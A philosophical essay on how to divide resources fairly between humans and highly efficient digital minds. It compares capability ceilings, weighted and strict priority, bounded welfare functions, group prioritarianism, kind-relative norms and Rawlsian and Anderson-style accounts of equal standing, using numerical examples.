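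So the threshold must represent a value that is not a benefit to anyone. Egalitarians can appeal to equality, and prioritarians can say that a benefit has greater value the worse off its recipient is. But the prioritarian reason weakens gradually as people become better off and does not disappear at the threshold. Fairness might stop mattering there, but we would still have to explain why. Segall also considers and rejects virtue, desert and autonomy.

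Segall says this argument doesn't apply to views about what people owe each other or to views limited to capabilities. A defender of the capability ceiling can therefore agree that a saturated mind's extra happiness would make the world better, and deny only that anyone owes that mind the means to it. This seems the most defensible form of the negative thesis. We already accept that it would be good if a friend or stranger had a delightful holiday, but that I don't wrong them by not paying for it.

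Segall points out that a view limited in this way is no longer an account of how good an outcome is overall. If super-beneficiaries' happiness makes the world better, we presumably have some reason to promote it, even if they have no claim to it. That reason might outweigh humans' claims when the gain is a thousand or a million times as large as theirs. To prevent this, a defender of the ceiling has to add that claims of justice take priority over making the world better, however much happiness is at stake.

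### Why a discount is not enough

The weaker shift thesis avoids giving gains above the threshold no weight at all. Suppose a unit of energy adds 1 to the welfare of a human below the threshold and k to that of a digital mind above it, and we multiply gains above the threshold by a weight d. The mind has the stronger claim whenever

d × k > 1

In the earlier example of a hundredfold discount, d is 0.01 and k is 1,000, so their product is 10. For any fixed weight d greater than zero, a mind with k above 1/d wins. Cutting d to 0.0001 protects the human only while k stays below 10,000, so the effect of a rule about justice would depend on progress in engineering.

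People who propose such weights usually have much smaller differences in mind. Corvino imagines €2,000 that would give a well-off man, Giulio, 20 units of utility or a poorer man, Marco, 17. A prioritarian might give Giulio's gains a weight of 5 and Marco's a weight of 7, so the money would go to Marco, by 119 to 100. But Giulio would get the money if he stood to gain 24 units, and a digital mind in his position that stood to gain 17,000 would get it by 85,000 to 119.

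The philosopher Thomas Nagel accepts a weighted form of priority. As Clayton and Williams explain in *Some Questions for Egalitarians*, he gives the worse-off greater weight but allows a large enough gain to a better-off person to win, whereas Rawls's principle for distributing income gives the worst-off absolute priority. Parfit (1995) begins *Equality or Priority?* with Nagel's example of a parent with one healthy, happy child and one who has a painful handicap. The family could move to a city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish, and the first child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the second would from the city. Nagel's position seems humane when both children are human, but if the healthy child could gain a million times as much as the other, it would leave the child with the handicap almost no protection.

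The shift thesis need not use a fixed weight. Segall quotes a version by Liam Shields, in which the weight of our reasons to benefit someone changes at a different rate once they have enough. That weight could keep falling as the person became better off. Whether this would limit a super-beneficiary's claims depends on how fast the weight fell.

### The price of strict priority

Zero is the only fixed weight for gains above the ceiling that is safe no matter how efficient digital minds become. The alternative is strict priority, which counts gains above the ceiling only when they don't compete with any gain below it. As Segall states the rule, a benefit below the ceiling takes priority "no matter how small, and no matter to how few individuals".

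Suppose a human has reached 99.99% of the ceiling, and the last 0.01% would take a hundredth of a unit of energy. A digital mind could use the same energy for a thousand years of ecstatic happiness. Both zero weight and strict priority require us to give the energy to the human, who would barely notice the gain. Crisp's exception for trivial benefits would avoid this result.

One of Segall's examples involves only one person, Bob, who has an equal chance of having either of two medical conditions and must choose a treatment before learning which he has. The line is again at 20. Treatment X would leave him at 21 in either case. Treatment Y would leave him at 19 in one case and 30 in the other, an average of 24.5. Segall thinks it plausible that Y is better for Bob, but a rule of strict priority below the line requires X. If Bob were a digital mind that Y might raise to 30,000 instead of 30,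 Y would average about 15,000, and the rule would still require X.

It would be absurd to protect Bob from such a good gamble. A capability theorist can avoid this by applying the rule only when different beings make competing claims, since a claim is something one being has against others. Segall accepts that this limit could apply to a view about what we owe each other, though not easily to a view about the goodness of outcomes.

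Risk to other people is harder to set aside. Segall argues that those who care about a threshold cannot abandon it when outcomes are uncertain, because they should still want people to have good prospects of reaching it. If so, removing a one-in-a-million chance that somebody will fall below the threshold would take priority over a certain and enormous gain above it. In a large population, somebody is always at risk, and one more doctor or safety inspection could always lower that risk slightly. In practice, strict priority would then be almost the same as giving gains above the threshold no weight.

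### Limiting what one mind can add

We could restrain super-beneficiaries without a threshold by using a function that gives each additional unit of welfare less value than the one before, and that never exceeds a fixed maximum. A simple example is

value = w / (1 + w)

where w is a being's welfare. A welfare of 1 has a value of 0.5, a welfare of 9 has a value of 0.9, and a welfare of 999 has a value of 0.999. The value never reaches 1, so a mind that already has a welfare of 9 can add less than 0.1 to the total, however much happier it becomes.

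Suppose a human's welfare is x with x units of energy, and a digital mind's is 1,000y with y units. One more unit adds 1/(1 + x)² to the total value if it goes to the human, and 1,000/(1 + 1,000y)² if it goes to the mind. The total is greatest when these are equal:

1 + 1,000y = √1,000 × (1 + x)

With 100 units to divide, x is about 96.9 and y about 3.1. The table compares this division with the results of other ways of valuing welfare. In the last row, welfare counts only up to 50, to imitate a ceiling.

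| Value of a welfare of w | Human's units | Mind's units |
|---|---|---|
| w | 0 | 100 |
| √w | 0.1 | 99.9 |
| ln(1 + w) | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| w/(1 + w) | 96.9 | 3.1 |
| w up to 50, and nothing more after that | 50 | 0.05, with 49.95 left over |

The square root and the logarithm both reduce the value of further gains, but neither has a maximum. Under the bounded function, the more efficient mind ends up with less energy, as it does under a ceiling. If it were a million times as efficient as the human, it would get only 0.1 units. The d in the earlier test is now 1/(1 + w)², which falls faster than k rises once the mind has more than a little energy.

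This rule has advantages over a ceiling. It never treats a gain as worthless, and it doesn't let a trivial gain to someone just below a line outweigh every gain above it. It also leaves no surplus for a second rule to distribute. In Raz's terms the rule is insatiable, because it always favours increasing someone's welfare further. But a mind already at 999 can add less than 0.001, so its unending demand for more does little harm to anyone with less.

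The bounded function w/(1 + w) still requires us to decide how much welfare is a lot, because the 1 is a choice of scale. If we write w/(s + w) instead, s is the welfare at which someone reaches half the maximum value. With a larger s, the value of further gains falls more slowly as welfare rises. We have to choose and justify s, much as others have to choose a threshold. We also need to compare the welfare of humans and digital minds on a common scale, which may be impossible in practice.

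Large numbers of minds can also take nearly everything under this function. If a thousand digital minds share the 100 units with the human, the human gets 2.1 units when s is 1 and nothing when s is 50. Counting welfare only up to 50 leaves the human 50 units, because the thousand minds need only the other 50 to reach that level. Two thousand minds, however, would get all 100 units, because each unit adds more value when it goes to them. The bounded function with s at 1 would still leave the human 0.6.

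### Hong's group prioritarianism

*Group prioritarianism* (Hong 2024) addresses the related problem of whether digital minds should replace humans altogether. Suppose the resources that sustain one happy human could sustain ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much welfare. If replacing that human with the ten makes the world better, then so does replacing each remaining human, and the best world is one with no humans.

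Most theories that judge the world only by welfare approve of every step, because both total and average welfare rise. A prioritarian who values welfare by its square root would value the human's life at √w and the ten new lives at 10 × √(100w), which is 100 times as much. Hong points out that ignoring welfare above the human maximum doesn't help, since ten beings at that level still count for more than one. The bounded function has the same problem, and so does a rule that adds up capability levels, because ten saturated minds have a total level of 10, compared with 1 for a single saturated human.

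One could object that minds who don't exist have no claim to be created. Hong considers the view that a world can be better only if it is better for somebody in particular. In its strong form, this view implies that worlds with different populations can't be ranked, so replacing humanity would not be an improvement. But replacing humanity would not be worse either, and Hong wants a theory on which it is worse.

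Hong's solution is to apply priority to groups instead of individuals. The value of a world with humans and super-beneficiaries is

g(total human welfare) + g(total welfare of super-beneficiaries)

where g gives each further unit of welfare less value. Hong thinks we already care about groups in this way. Suppose we could either save 100 polar bears, each with 5 units of welfare a year, or build a mall that would give 1,000 people 1 extra unit each and wipe out the bears. The mall would add 1,000 units and cost only 500, but many people would save the bears. They might explain this by the value of biodiversity. Hong explains it by the loss of all the welfare of a group that has much less than humanity.

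If g is a square root and super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, they should get 99.9% of all resources and humans 0.1%. If they are 10,000 times as efficient, humans should get 0.01%, the share in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. With a logarithm, each group gets half. Let h and s be the two groups' shares of resources. Then

ln h + ln(1,000 × s) = ln h + ln s + ln 1,000

The last term is a constant, so it doesn't affect the best division. For the same reason, the number of digital minds doesn't affect it either, so a billion of them would get the same half as a thousand. Neither a capability ceiling nor a bounded function for individuals can make the division independent of their number.

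The implications of Hong's view depend on how we divide beings into groups. The view becomes ordinary prioritarianism if each individual is a group, and something like utilitarianism if everyone belongs to one group. Hong suggests that groups matter when membership helps explain large differences in welfare, which would separate humans from super-beneficiaries. But Hong also says that we should decide which groups matter partly by using our judgements about fair distribution. People who already disagree about whether humans deserve a separate share would then disagree about whether humans are a relevant group.

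Hong's view can also favour creating groups for bad reasons. In one of Hong's examples, a society with a total welfare of 1,000 begins to oppress bald people slightly and so splits into two groups, with totals of 490 and 500. The sum of the square roots then rises from about 32 to about 44. To avoid calling this an improvement, Hong holds that we cannot rank worlds with different groups. But then introducing the oppression doesn't make the world worse either, which Hong admits is unattractive. The same rule implies that a world of humans and super-beneficiaries is neither better nor worse than a world of humans alone.

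Another of Hong's cases compares the Few, a handful of extremely fortunate royals, with the Masses, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. If g levels off quickly enough, adding one mediocre royal life is better than doubling the welfare of everyone in the Masses. A logarithm rarely has this result, because doubling a group's welfare always adds about 0.69, and one mediocre life would not double the total of the Few. The bounded function w/(1 + w) easily does, because a group with a very large total is already close to the maximum. This function is therefore dangerous to apply to groups, even though it is the most effective at limiting a single mind's claims.

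Hong responds that humans should be careful about always favouring the more numerous group, since insects outnumber us, and that any theory that protects humanity will have some unwelcome results. This is reasonable up to a point, but if a billion digital minds were suffering, the fact that their group had received its share would do little to help them. Like a fixed allocation for humans, group prioritarianism protects a small group by ignoring how its members compare with the members of a larger one.

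### Whether capability still matters

There is still reason to measure capability even if a bounded function can limit the claims of the most efficient mind. The function only determines how quickly claims weaken, not what they are about, and a measure of welfare still gives the wrong answer about some beings who are bad at becoming happy.

A digital mind might get only a thousandth as much welfare from energy as a human does. Its welfare would stay so low that the bounded function would give it a strong claim and assign it about 67 of 100 units, leaving about 33 for the human. This might be right if the mind needs that much energy to think or communicate. But if it already does those things as well as anyone, and its designer made it hard to please, it has an expensive taste. A measure of capability can distinguish the two cases, as long as contentment is not a capability that everyone must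 have.

Sen's cheerful disabled man has the opposite problem. Suppose a device that would let him move about would raise his welfare from 10 to 11, a gain with a value of about 0.008 under the bounded function. Spending the same money on a gloomy neighbour who can walk would raise the neighbour's welfare from 1 to 2, a gain with a value of 0.167. The neighbour's claim is 22 times as strong, and the function gives no weight to the disabled man's inability to move about.

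Corvino has a similar worry about people who have grown used to deprivation, and suggests basing priority on capabilities or income instead of welfare. We could combine this with a bounded function, so that each gain in mobility or knowledge counted for less than the one before and no being could add more than a fixed amount. A digital mind a thousand times as good at acquiring these capabilities would then get about 3 units out of 100, as it did when we measured welfare, and its further gains would still count for something.

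Unlike bounded weighting, the idea of capability identifies which beings lack something that others should help provide. But bounded weighting can limit the claims of a very efficient mind without it. People who accept this role for capability can use a ceiling if they are willing to let small shortfalls outrank enormous gains, or a bounded function if they are not.

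## Whether the ceiling is only a human scale

So far, humans and digital minds have shared one ceiling, which takes a human 100 units of energy to reach and an efficient digital mind 1. If people set that ceiling at the level of a good human life, a digital mind may reasonably ask why its claims should end where human abilities happen to end. People could instead give each kind of being its own ceiling, based on how that kind characteristically lives, but some of those ceilings might be too high to protect anyone else.

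### A ceiling at the human level

Nussbaum drew her list of capabilities from reflection on human life. Begon (2017), in *Capabilities for All?*, explains that Nussbaum originally asked what a life must contain for us to count it as human. She expected people to answer by examining human experience from the inside and testing their answers in discussion. Her own early answers included food and drink, shelter, mobility, sexual satisfaction, practical reason and play. She also distinguished two thresholds, a lower one for a life that is human at all and a higher one for a flourishing life.

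Nussbaum now asks people to accept her list only for political purposes, whatever else they believe about the good life. But its contents still come from what humans have learned about being human. UNDP's maximum of 18 years of schooling also comes from human experience, and a digital mind might complete that schooling in an afternoon.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that many of the goods on such lists can reach superhuman levels. Friendship might consist of loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared past, and a digital mind could have more of all three, with more friends, than a human can. On one philosophical account, the best achievements come from plans that divide into ever more intricate sub-plans, so a mind whose attention never wandered could achieve far more than we can. Every human adult has done something wrong, but a digital mind could have perfect moral motivation from the start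 of its life.

None of these goods seems to stop being valuable at the limit of human ability. A threshold at exactly the human level is therefore suspicious, much as Shulman and Bostrom are suspicious of claims that human-sized minds are the most efficient. They add that even if human size were ideal, human brain structure would not be. Much of the cortex processes detailed vision, yet blind people are as aware as anyone else and matter as much.

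A defender of the ceiling can accept that more knowledge would be good for a digital mind but deny that anyone owes it the means to learn more. We would still have to explain why other people's duties end at a level that suits humans. If mice had written the first list of capabilities, they might have set the ceiling for knowledge at being able to find the way home. We would want a better reason for that ceiling than that mice can't know much more.

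Some functionings are impossible for humans. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) describe future AI systems that could split into many duplicates, merge them back into one agent, or restore themselves from a saved copy. Suppose a society adds merging to its list of capabilities. Humans cannot merge, so a ceiling at the human level would be zero, and a law against merging would deprive nobody. If the society instead set the ceiling at a level typical of digital minds, no amount of spending could bring any human up to it.

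We could avoid both results by describing capabilities more generally. Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* discusses the view that different things are good in themselves for different animals, such as flying for birds but not for fish. Flying lets birds find food, mate and escape predators, and fish benefit from moving freely for similar reasons, so this difference doesn't show that each species needs its own theory of welfare. Similarly, merging might be one way of being close to others, which Nussbaum already includes under affiliation. A mind with good friendships would then lack nothing important if it couldn't merge, but a mind with no other way to be close to anyone would have a claim.

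This makes it easier to include unfamiliar functionings, but it doesn't establish how much affiliation is enough. Schramme's criticism of the "meta-capability" for health also showed that a broad enough entry can seem to have unlimited value.

### A separate norm for each kind

Nussbaum doesn't apply the human list to other animals. OpenGlobalRights' *Justice for Animals*, a critical review of her 2023 book on what justice requires for animals, explains her approach. She thinks each animal should be able to flourish in its own way, which requires the capabilities that matter in its characteristic form of life. These usually depend on its species. An elephant, for example, needs to travel long distances, forage and bathe in mud.

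This is a *kind-relative norm*, a threshold set by the characteristic way of life of a being's own kind. It is attractive because it doesn't imply that elephants are deprived if they can't read, or that humans are deprived if they never bathe in mud.

The reviewer mainly objects that a list of valuable capabilities doesn't tell us what to do when they conflict. Cats characteristically roam and climb, but roaming cats in cities die younger. Nussbaum would keep them indoors because she thinks cats are adaptable. She would also stop predators from killing other animals if this became possible, although hunting is central to how a lion lives. The reviewer replies that if a species can simply adapt to a new way of life, it is hard to say when we wrong its members by changing how they live. The objection is much stronger for digital minds, since an engineer can alter what they want and do far more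 easily than anyone can retrain a lion.

Another objection is that the norm depends on an animal's group. In *Our fellow creatures*, McMahan (2005) defends *moral individualism*, the view that how we should treat a being depends on its own characteristics, not its group membership. He uses it against people who think that being human is enough to give someone a higher moral status than an animal. A kind-relative norm differs from that view because it can give all species equal status, but it still makes an individual's needs depend on facts about other members of its species. An unusually clever elephant, for example, might benefit from things that ordinary elephants never use.

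There are facts about how most wild animals' species live, but digital minds have no natural kind. We could group them by architecture, training data, developer or the work they do, and each grouping would give a different norm. Shulman and Bostrom mention an Aristotelian view on which a being flourishes by fulfilling its *telos*, or essential purpose. They suggest that a digital mind's telos might come from the process that shaped it or from its creator's intentions. In the latter case, the creator also decides how much the mind needs to flourish.

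Consider again a digital mind that needs 10,000 units of energy, now sharing 500 with just the four humans, who need 100 each. Its designer intended it to explore enormous mathematical structures, and living that way takes all 10,000. Leximin brings everyone to the same level:

level = 500 / (400 + 10,000) = 0.048

The mind gets about 481 units and each human gets about 5. The table shows how the result depends on the designer's choice.

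| Units the mind needs to meet its norm | Level everyone reaches | Each human gets | The mind gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1, with 99 left over |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 36 | 357 |
| 10,000 | 0.048 | 4.8 | 481 |
| 1 million | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 499.8 |

If we maximise the sum of levels instead, the mind that needs 10,000 units again comes last. It gets the 100 units that the humans can't claim and reaches a level of 0.01. This protects the humans but leaves the mind with almost nothing by its own standard, although it has as much energy as any human and may be able to do a great deal with it.

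A designer could also set the norm very low. A company might build a mind with the abilities of a gifted scientist, intend it only to sort invoices, and give it the 1 unit this requires. By the norm for invoice sorters, the mind would be flourishing. Anyone who thinks it has a complaint must appeal to what it could do, not what its kind is for.

### Capacity and potential

It is also hard to define what a being could do. Rethink Priorities considers a pig that will spend its life in a small crate. If we consider only the life it will actually have, the pig can't do well, and we miss that confining it is a tragedy. But if we include the possibility that someone re-engineers its brain to feel unlimited pleasure, it could do better than any animal alive. Rethink Priorities avoids both extremes by considering only the normal variation within the species.

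It also quotes the philosopher Peter Vallentyne's distinction between capacity and potential. Most adults have the potential to play a simple piano piece, because they could learn, but only a few have the capacity to play one now. Vallentyne thinks we should focus on the capacity for well-being, so an ordinary pig doesn't acquire enormous claims just because an engineer might transform it.

Neither idea helps much with digital minds. They have no normal variation independent of what designers choose to build. And while a human needs months of practice to turn potential into capacity, a digital mind might install the ability to play the piano in a second.

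Begon (2013), in *Policy Without Paternalism*, explains a similar distinction that Nussbaum makes. *Basic* capabilities are innate faculties that make later development possible, such as an infant's capacity to develop practical reason. *Internal* capabilities are the abilities that result from this development, and *combined* capabilities also require the right external conditions. Someone has the combined capability for free expression only if they can form and express ideas and the law lets them do so. It is unclear which faculties of a digital mind are innate. If we count everything that its hardware could support after an update, an invoice sorter might have the same basic capabilities as a mathematician. We could instead count only what its current software can develop into, but then its designer again sets the limit.

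### The mouse and the mathematician

Philosophers have already met part of this problem in thinking about animals. In 2005 Vallentyne pointed out that if we care about equality of welfare, and mice count, ordinary mice have a much stronger claim to resources than almost any human, because a mouse's life contains so much less welfare. We would have to transfer vast resources from people to mice, which he called the "problematic conclusion".

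Other philosophers have used the same conclusion for different purposes. Shelly Kagan uses it against the view that all animals have equal moral status, since that view seems to require enormous transfers to mice and snakes, and perhaps even to flies. Tatjana Višak argues that a theory of welfare must be mistaken if it implies that humans and other animals differ so much in how well off they are.

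Suppose a mouse has a welfare of 9 and could reach 10, while a human has a welfare of 10 and could reach 100. If we can add one unit of welfare to either, and want to help whoever has less, we should help the mouse. This seems wrong, because the mouse is thriving and the human is miserable. With only one mouse it wouldn't matter much, since the mouse can gain only one more unit. But there are billions of mice, and all of them would come before any human with a welfare above 10.

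Measuring each being's welfare as a fraction of its own maximum gives the human (0.1) priority over the mouse (0.9), but it can also give priority to a being that is far better off. A digital mind with a welfare of 900 and a maximum of 10,000 scores 0.09, so it would come before the human, although it is ninety times as well off.

A third measure is to compare each being with its own maximum or with 100, whichever is lower, and to count nobody as having more than enough. This leaves the mouse at 0.9 and the human at 0.1 but gives the digital mind a score of 1. Each of the three measures puts a different being first:

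| Being | Welfare | Highest possible welfare | Share of its own maximum | Share of its own maximum or 100, whichever is lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | **9** | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Human | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | **0.1** |
| Digital mind | 900 | 10,000 | **0.09** | 1 |

The numbers in bold show who is worst off on each measure. The third measure gives the answers most people would want, since it counts the miserable human as worse off than both the thriving mouse and the fabulously happy machine. But that is because we chose 100, the most welfare a human can have, as the ceiling for beings capable of more. That choice looks self-serving unless we can find a reason for it that doesn't depend on being human.

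### The same person on different hardware

A good test for any such reason is whether it treats people consistently when they become digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom discuss two principles that Bostrom had proposed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. The *principle of substrate non-discrimination* holds that two beings have equal moral status if they function alike and have the same conscious experience, whatever they are made of. The *principle of ontogeny non-discrimination* applies the same rule to beings that differ only in how they came into existence.

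In the earlier example, a human has her brain scanned and lives on as a digital mind, or *upload*, needing 1 unit of energy instead of 100. She thinks, feels and acts just as she did before. A ceiling on capabilities can treat her consistently, because she reaches the same level as before with less energy. But if her claims depended on being a biological human, she would lose them when she was uploaded, even though her thoughts and experiences hadn't changed.

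Suppose she then expands her memory and learns to hold a hundred conversations at once, and her new way of life takes 50 units. Under a kind-relative norm, we have to decide whether she still belongs to the human kind. If she doesn't, her claim rises from 1 unit to 50 because of changes she chose to make, and anyone else could increase their claim the same way.

If she still belongs to the human kind, her claim stays at 1 unit. But somebody could build a digital mind from scratch with exactly the functionality and experience she now has. That mind would have a claim to 50 units because it was never human, even though the two would differ only in how they came into existence.

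The two principles concern moral status, and beings of equal status can have claims to different amounts of resources. A person who needs a wheelchair has a claim to more than someone who doesn't. But that larger claim comes from a difference in need, and the improved upload and the newly built mind need exactly the same things, so it is hard to see what could justify giving one of them fifty times as much energy.

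The same reasoning counts against basing a norm on what a mind's creator intended. Two companies could run identical minds, one intended for invoices and the other for mathematics, and under that norm the second mind would have a claim to 10,000 times as much energy as the first.

The principles apply most clearly to exact duplicates. Shulman and Bostrom warn that some digital minds will differ from each other more than a human differs from a cat, and that our duties to them may differ too. So we can use the test to rule out some ceilings, but not to find the right one.

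### Persons without a human scale

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar start from Rawls's idea, which doesn't mention human biology, that someone is a full and equal member of society if they have two *moral powers*. The first is a capacity for a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The second is a capacity for a conception of the good, the ability to form, revise and pursue one's own idea of a worthwhile life.

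Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system could have both powers without having any conscious experience. Rawls wanted an account of persons that citizens could share despite their religious and philosophical disagreements, so that account can't depend on a disputed theory of consciousness. Sentience also doesn't seem necessary for cooperating fairly or pursuing a plan of life. Their artificial persons therefore include systems that a hedonist would say have no welfare. They don't think any current AI system has the two powers, and they expect that future systems would acquire them only if people designed them to.

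This view limits super-beneficiaries' claims without setting a ceiling. Rawls held that the weight of a citizen's claims depends on their needs as a citizen and not on the intensity of their desires. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that the state should not inspect its citizens' inner lives to learn how much they enjoy what they receive. Pleasures a thousand times as intense as ours would therefore not give a mind a greater claim.

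In the simplest case, Rawls's theory would divide the 500 units equally, giving the four humans and the mathematical mind 100 each, however much the mind's ambitions require. But the mind's claim would grow with the budget, so if there were a million units, each of the five would get 200,000, however little they needed. Sen's objection about disabled people would also still apply, since an equal division ignores differences in need.

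Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think we should accept artificial beings as persons but rethink what persons owe each other, perhaps with separate principles for different forms of life. They don't recommend giving artificial persons the same set of rights as humans. Artificial persons might need maintenance instead of health care, for example, and one person, one vote would make little sense for a being that could split at will.

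An upload with the same moral powers as before would keep her status, and improving herself wouldn't raise it. So the view's treatment of status passes the test of substrate non-discrimination. But separate principles for each form of life could bring back the problems of a kind-relative norm. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether a human could opt in to the constitution that governed artificial persons. If that constitution were more generous, humans would have a reason to upload themselves just to get a larger share.

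Powerful minds might also have little reason to accept any of this. Rawls thought that people have reason to cooperate when they are roughly equal in power, resources are moderately scarce, and nobody can dominate everyone else. Artificial persons might be able to cooperate with humans but have no need to. They could still be wrong to ignore our claims, but they would lack one of the reasons Rawls gives for respecting them.

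### Equality above a minimum

People have the two moral powers to different degrees, and some digital minds might have them to a much greater degree than any human. But Rawls thought that everyone who has them to a certain minimum degree is equal. He called such a feature a *range property*. Being inside a circle is an example, because all points inside the circle are equally inside it, even though some are nearer the centre.

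Range properties answer an old worry about human equality, which is that if humans matter more than chimpanzees because they have greater mental abilities, clever humans should matter more than others. This doesn't follow if what matters is being above some minimum level of ability. The same reasoning would stop a digital mind from claiming a higher status because its abilities are greater than ours.

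A ceiling on status would not stop a super-beneficiary from having stronger claims than a human, because its claims depend on the size of the benefits, not on superior status. If a unit of energy gives a human a benefit of 1 and a digital mind of equal status a benefit of 1,000, the digital mind still has the stronger claim to the energy.

One could also draw a smaller circle inside ours. A digital mind might say that what really matters is never acting unjustly, and that all minds with this property are equal. Every human would then fall outside the circle. We need a reason to prefer the larger circle besides being in it ourselves.

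Howells-Whitaker and Lazar offer a way to choose. They consider a rule that AI systems must have a certain degree of sentience to count as persons. The rule might exclude a system as sentient as a lobster and include one as sentient as a dolphin, even if both had the two moral powers. They object that this cut-off would be arbitrary, because sentience isn't what enables someone to play the part of a citizen. A minimum level of the moral powers isn't arbitrary in this way, since someone below it can't take part in fair cooperation. This also gives us a reason to reject the smaller circle, because fair cooperation requires people to be reliably just but doesn't require that they have never done anything wrong.

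Infants and people with severe intellectual disabilities are still hard cases, because they may lack the moral powers. Rawls replied that infants count because they have the potential to develop these powers. He left the other cases largely unresolved, which Nussbaum and others found unsatisfactory. Counting potential would also include a lot of software, since an ordinary program might acquire the moral powers in its next update.

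The idea of a range property can explain capability ceilings as well as status. The formula for a capability ceiling, c(x) = min(1, x/r), gives everyone with at least r units the same score, much as every point inside a circle is equally inside it. So we can require of a capability ceiling what Howells-Whitaker and Lazar require of a minimum for personhood, that reaching it makes a difference to something that matters. For literacy or mobility, we need to know what people must be able to read or where they must be able to go, and why.

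### Control over parts of a life

Begon criticises Nussbaum's thresholds for excluding some humans, and Begon's alternative may suit digital minds as well. Nussbaum understands a capability as the opportunity to achieve a particular valuable functioning. But some asexual people neither have nor want the capability for sexual satisfaction, and some deaf people don't regard hearing as something they lack. If the state offers them treatment on the grounds that a dignified life requires the chance to achieve these functionings, it implies that their lives are undignified.

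Begon proposes understanding capabilities as opportunities to control certain areas, or *domains*, of our lives. People would have to agree only on which domains are important, not on what to do in them. A religious celibate and a believer in free love can both want control over their own sexuality. Deaf people would have a claim to the help they need for the sensory experience they want. That help might include a cochlear implant, but it could equally be visible signals and education in sign language.

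This also applies to an uploaded human. Under Nussbaum's approach, a society might insist on offering her a robotic body because touch and taste are part of a truly human life. Under Begon's, it could offer the body as one option among others. Instead of control over her bodily health, she would have control over who may copy, pause or edit her. An upload and a biological human would therefore have claims to control the same parts of their lives, whatever they are made of and however they choose to live.

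Begon still identifies the domains by asking what people must control to lead a dignified *human* life. But the restriction to humans seems easy to drop, since a being with its own aims has reason to want control over what happens to its mind whether or not it is human. The approach also handles abilities that no human has. For example, a law against merging might interfere with a mind's control over its relationships, even if nobody thinks merging is essential to a good life.

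Saying that a mind should have control over a domain doesn't settle how much control is enough. If a mind has a claim to the sensory experience it wants, and it wants to watch every star in the galaxy at once, its claim on resources could be enormous. The mathematical mind might say that it needs 10,000 units to control its own intellectual life. Letting individuals choose how they function in a domain may be better for people with unusual aims, but it also lets them choose aims that require vast resources.

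Begon places some limits on the approach. She denies that people are entitled to as many capabilities as possible, or to whichever ones they prefer. In her view, an aggressive person could practise martial arts as recreation, but people are unlikely to agree that aggression is an important domain in its own right. She also assumes that nobody may use their capabilities in a way that pushes others below a threshold. But this presupposes a threshold, and her proposal concerns what capabilities are, not how much of each we can claim.

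The improved upload would therefore keep the same domains, but the approach doesn't specify whether she could claim 50 units to control them or only 1.

### What it takes to stand as an equal

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1999 that egalitarians should care more about how people relate to each other than about who has how much. In her view, citizens owe each other the capabilities they need to avoid oppression and take part in society as equals. These capabilities include being able to stay alive and think for oneself, to work and make contracts, to vote and speak in public, and to use the same streets, shops and schools as everyone else.

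Anderson didn't think society had to provide every valuable ability. It need not teach people to play cards, for example, because someone who plays cards badly is still an equal citizen. In the United States, people need to be literate in English, but they don't need a second language or a doctorate. They need enough decent food, but not gourmet meals. With votes, though, people need the same number as everyone else to be equal. Once everyone has enough to stand as an equal, Anderson found further inequalities of income much less troubling, as long as the rich can't easily turn their money into status or political influence.

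Here the ceiling comes from what people need to relate to one another as equal members of a society. They need to read well enough to follow public debate, understand a contract and find work. A mind that can already do these things can't claim more knowledge as a matter of equal standing, even if it could learn a thousand times as much. The same reason limits the claims of a human genius, so the ceiling doesn't depend on the maximum abilities of our species.

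The mathematical mind would have to show what it needs to live, work and vote alongside the four humans. If it needs 20 units, the total claim is 420, and the budget of 500 is enough for everyone. The mind's ambition to explore mathematics would be like an interest in gourmet food. It could use its own resources for this, but others wouldn't have to contribute.

This doesn't work if the mind needs 10,000 units just to run. Anderson thought that someone who can't use their legs may have a claim to a wheelchair and an adapted van, because citizens need different resources to function as equals. A mind that needs many resources to run seems to have the same kind of claim, and leximin would again give it 481 units. Anderson's standard can rule out resource-intensive aims, but it can't reduce the resources a mind needs to run, so a society might still need to control what designers build.

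The standard handles the case of the uploaded human well. She has a claim to take part in society as she did before, and a law that denied her a vote because she now runs on a computer would wrong her. She needs electricity and protection from tampering instead of food and shelter, but these serve the same purpose of keeping her alive and able to make her own decisions. If she improves herself, her new abilities don't give her a claim to more resources, any more than a doctorate would. A digital mind built from scratch with the same abilities would have the same claims, so the standard satisfies both principles of non-discrimination.

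Since the ceiling depends on what a particular society requires of its members, digital minds could raise it beyond human reach, much as Wikler's enhanced population might build a society too complicated for ordinary people. Anderson's approach gives humans a reason to object, because a society that conducts its affairs in a way some members can't follow does not treat them as equals. Digital minds would then have to slow down or provide help, but the approach doesn't settle how much inconvenience they would have to accept.

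Equal standing also can't account for every claim. A mouse or a digital mind too simple to understand a law can't be a fellow citizen, but it still matters whether it suffers. Anderson recognised humanitarian duties, such as relieving famine, that people owe to all humans, not only fellow citizens. We would have to extend those duties to other beings that can suffer, and base them on the suffering itself. A mind in agony would then have a claim to relief even if it already had everything it needed to vote, work and argue in public as an equal.
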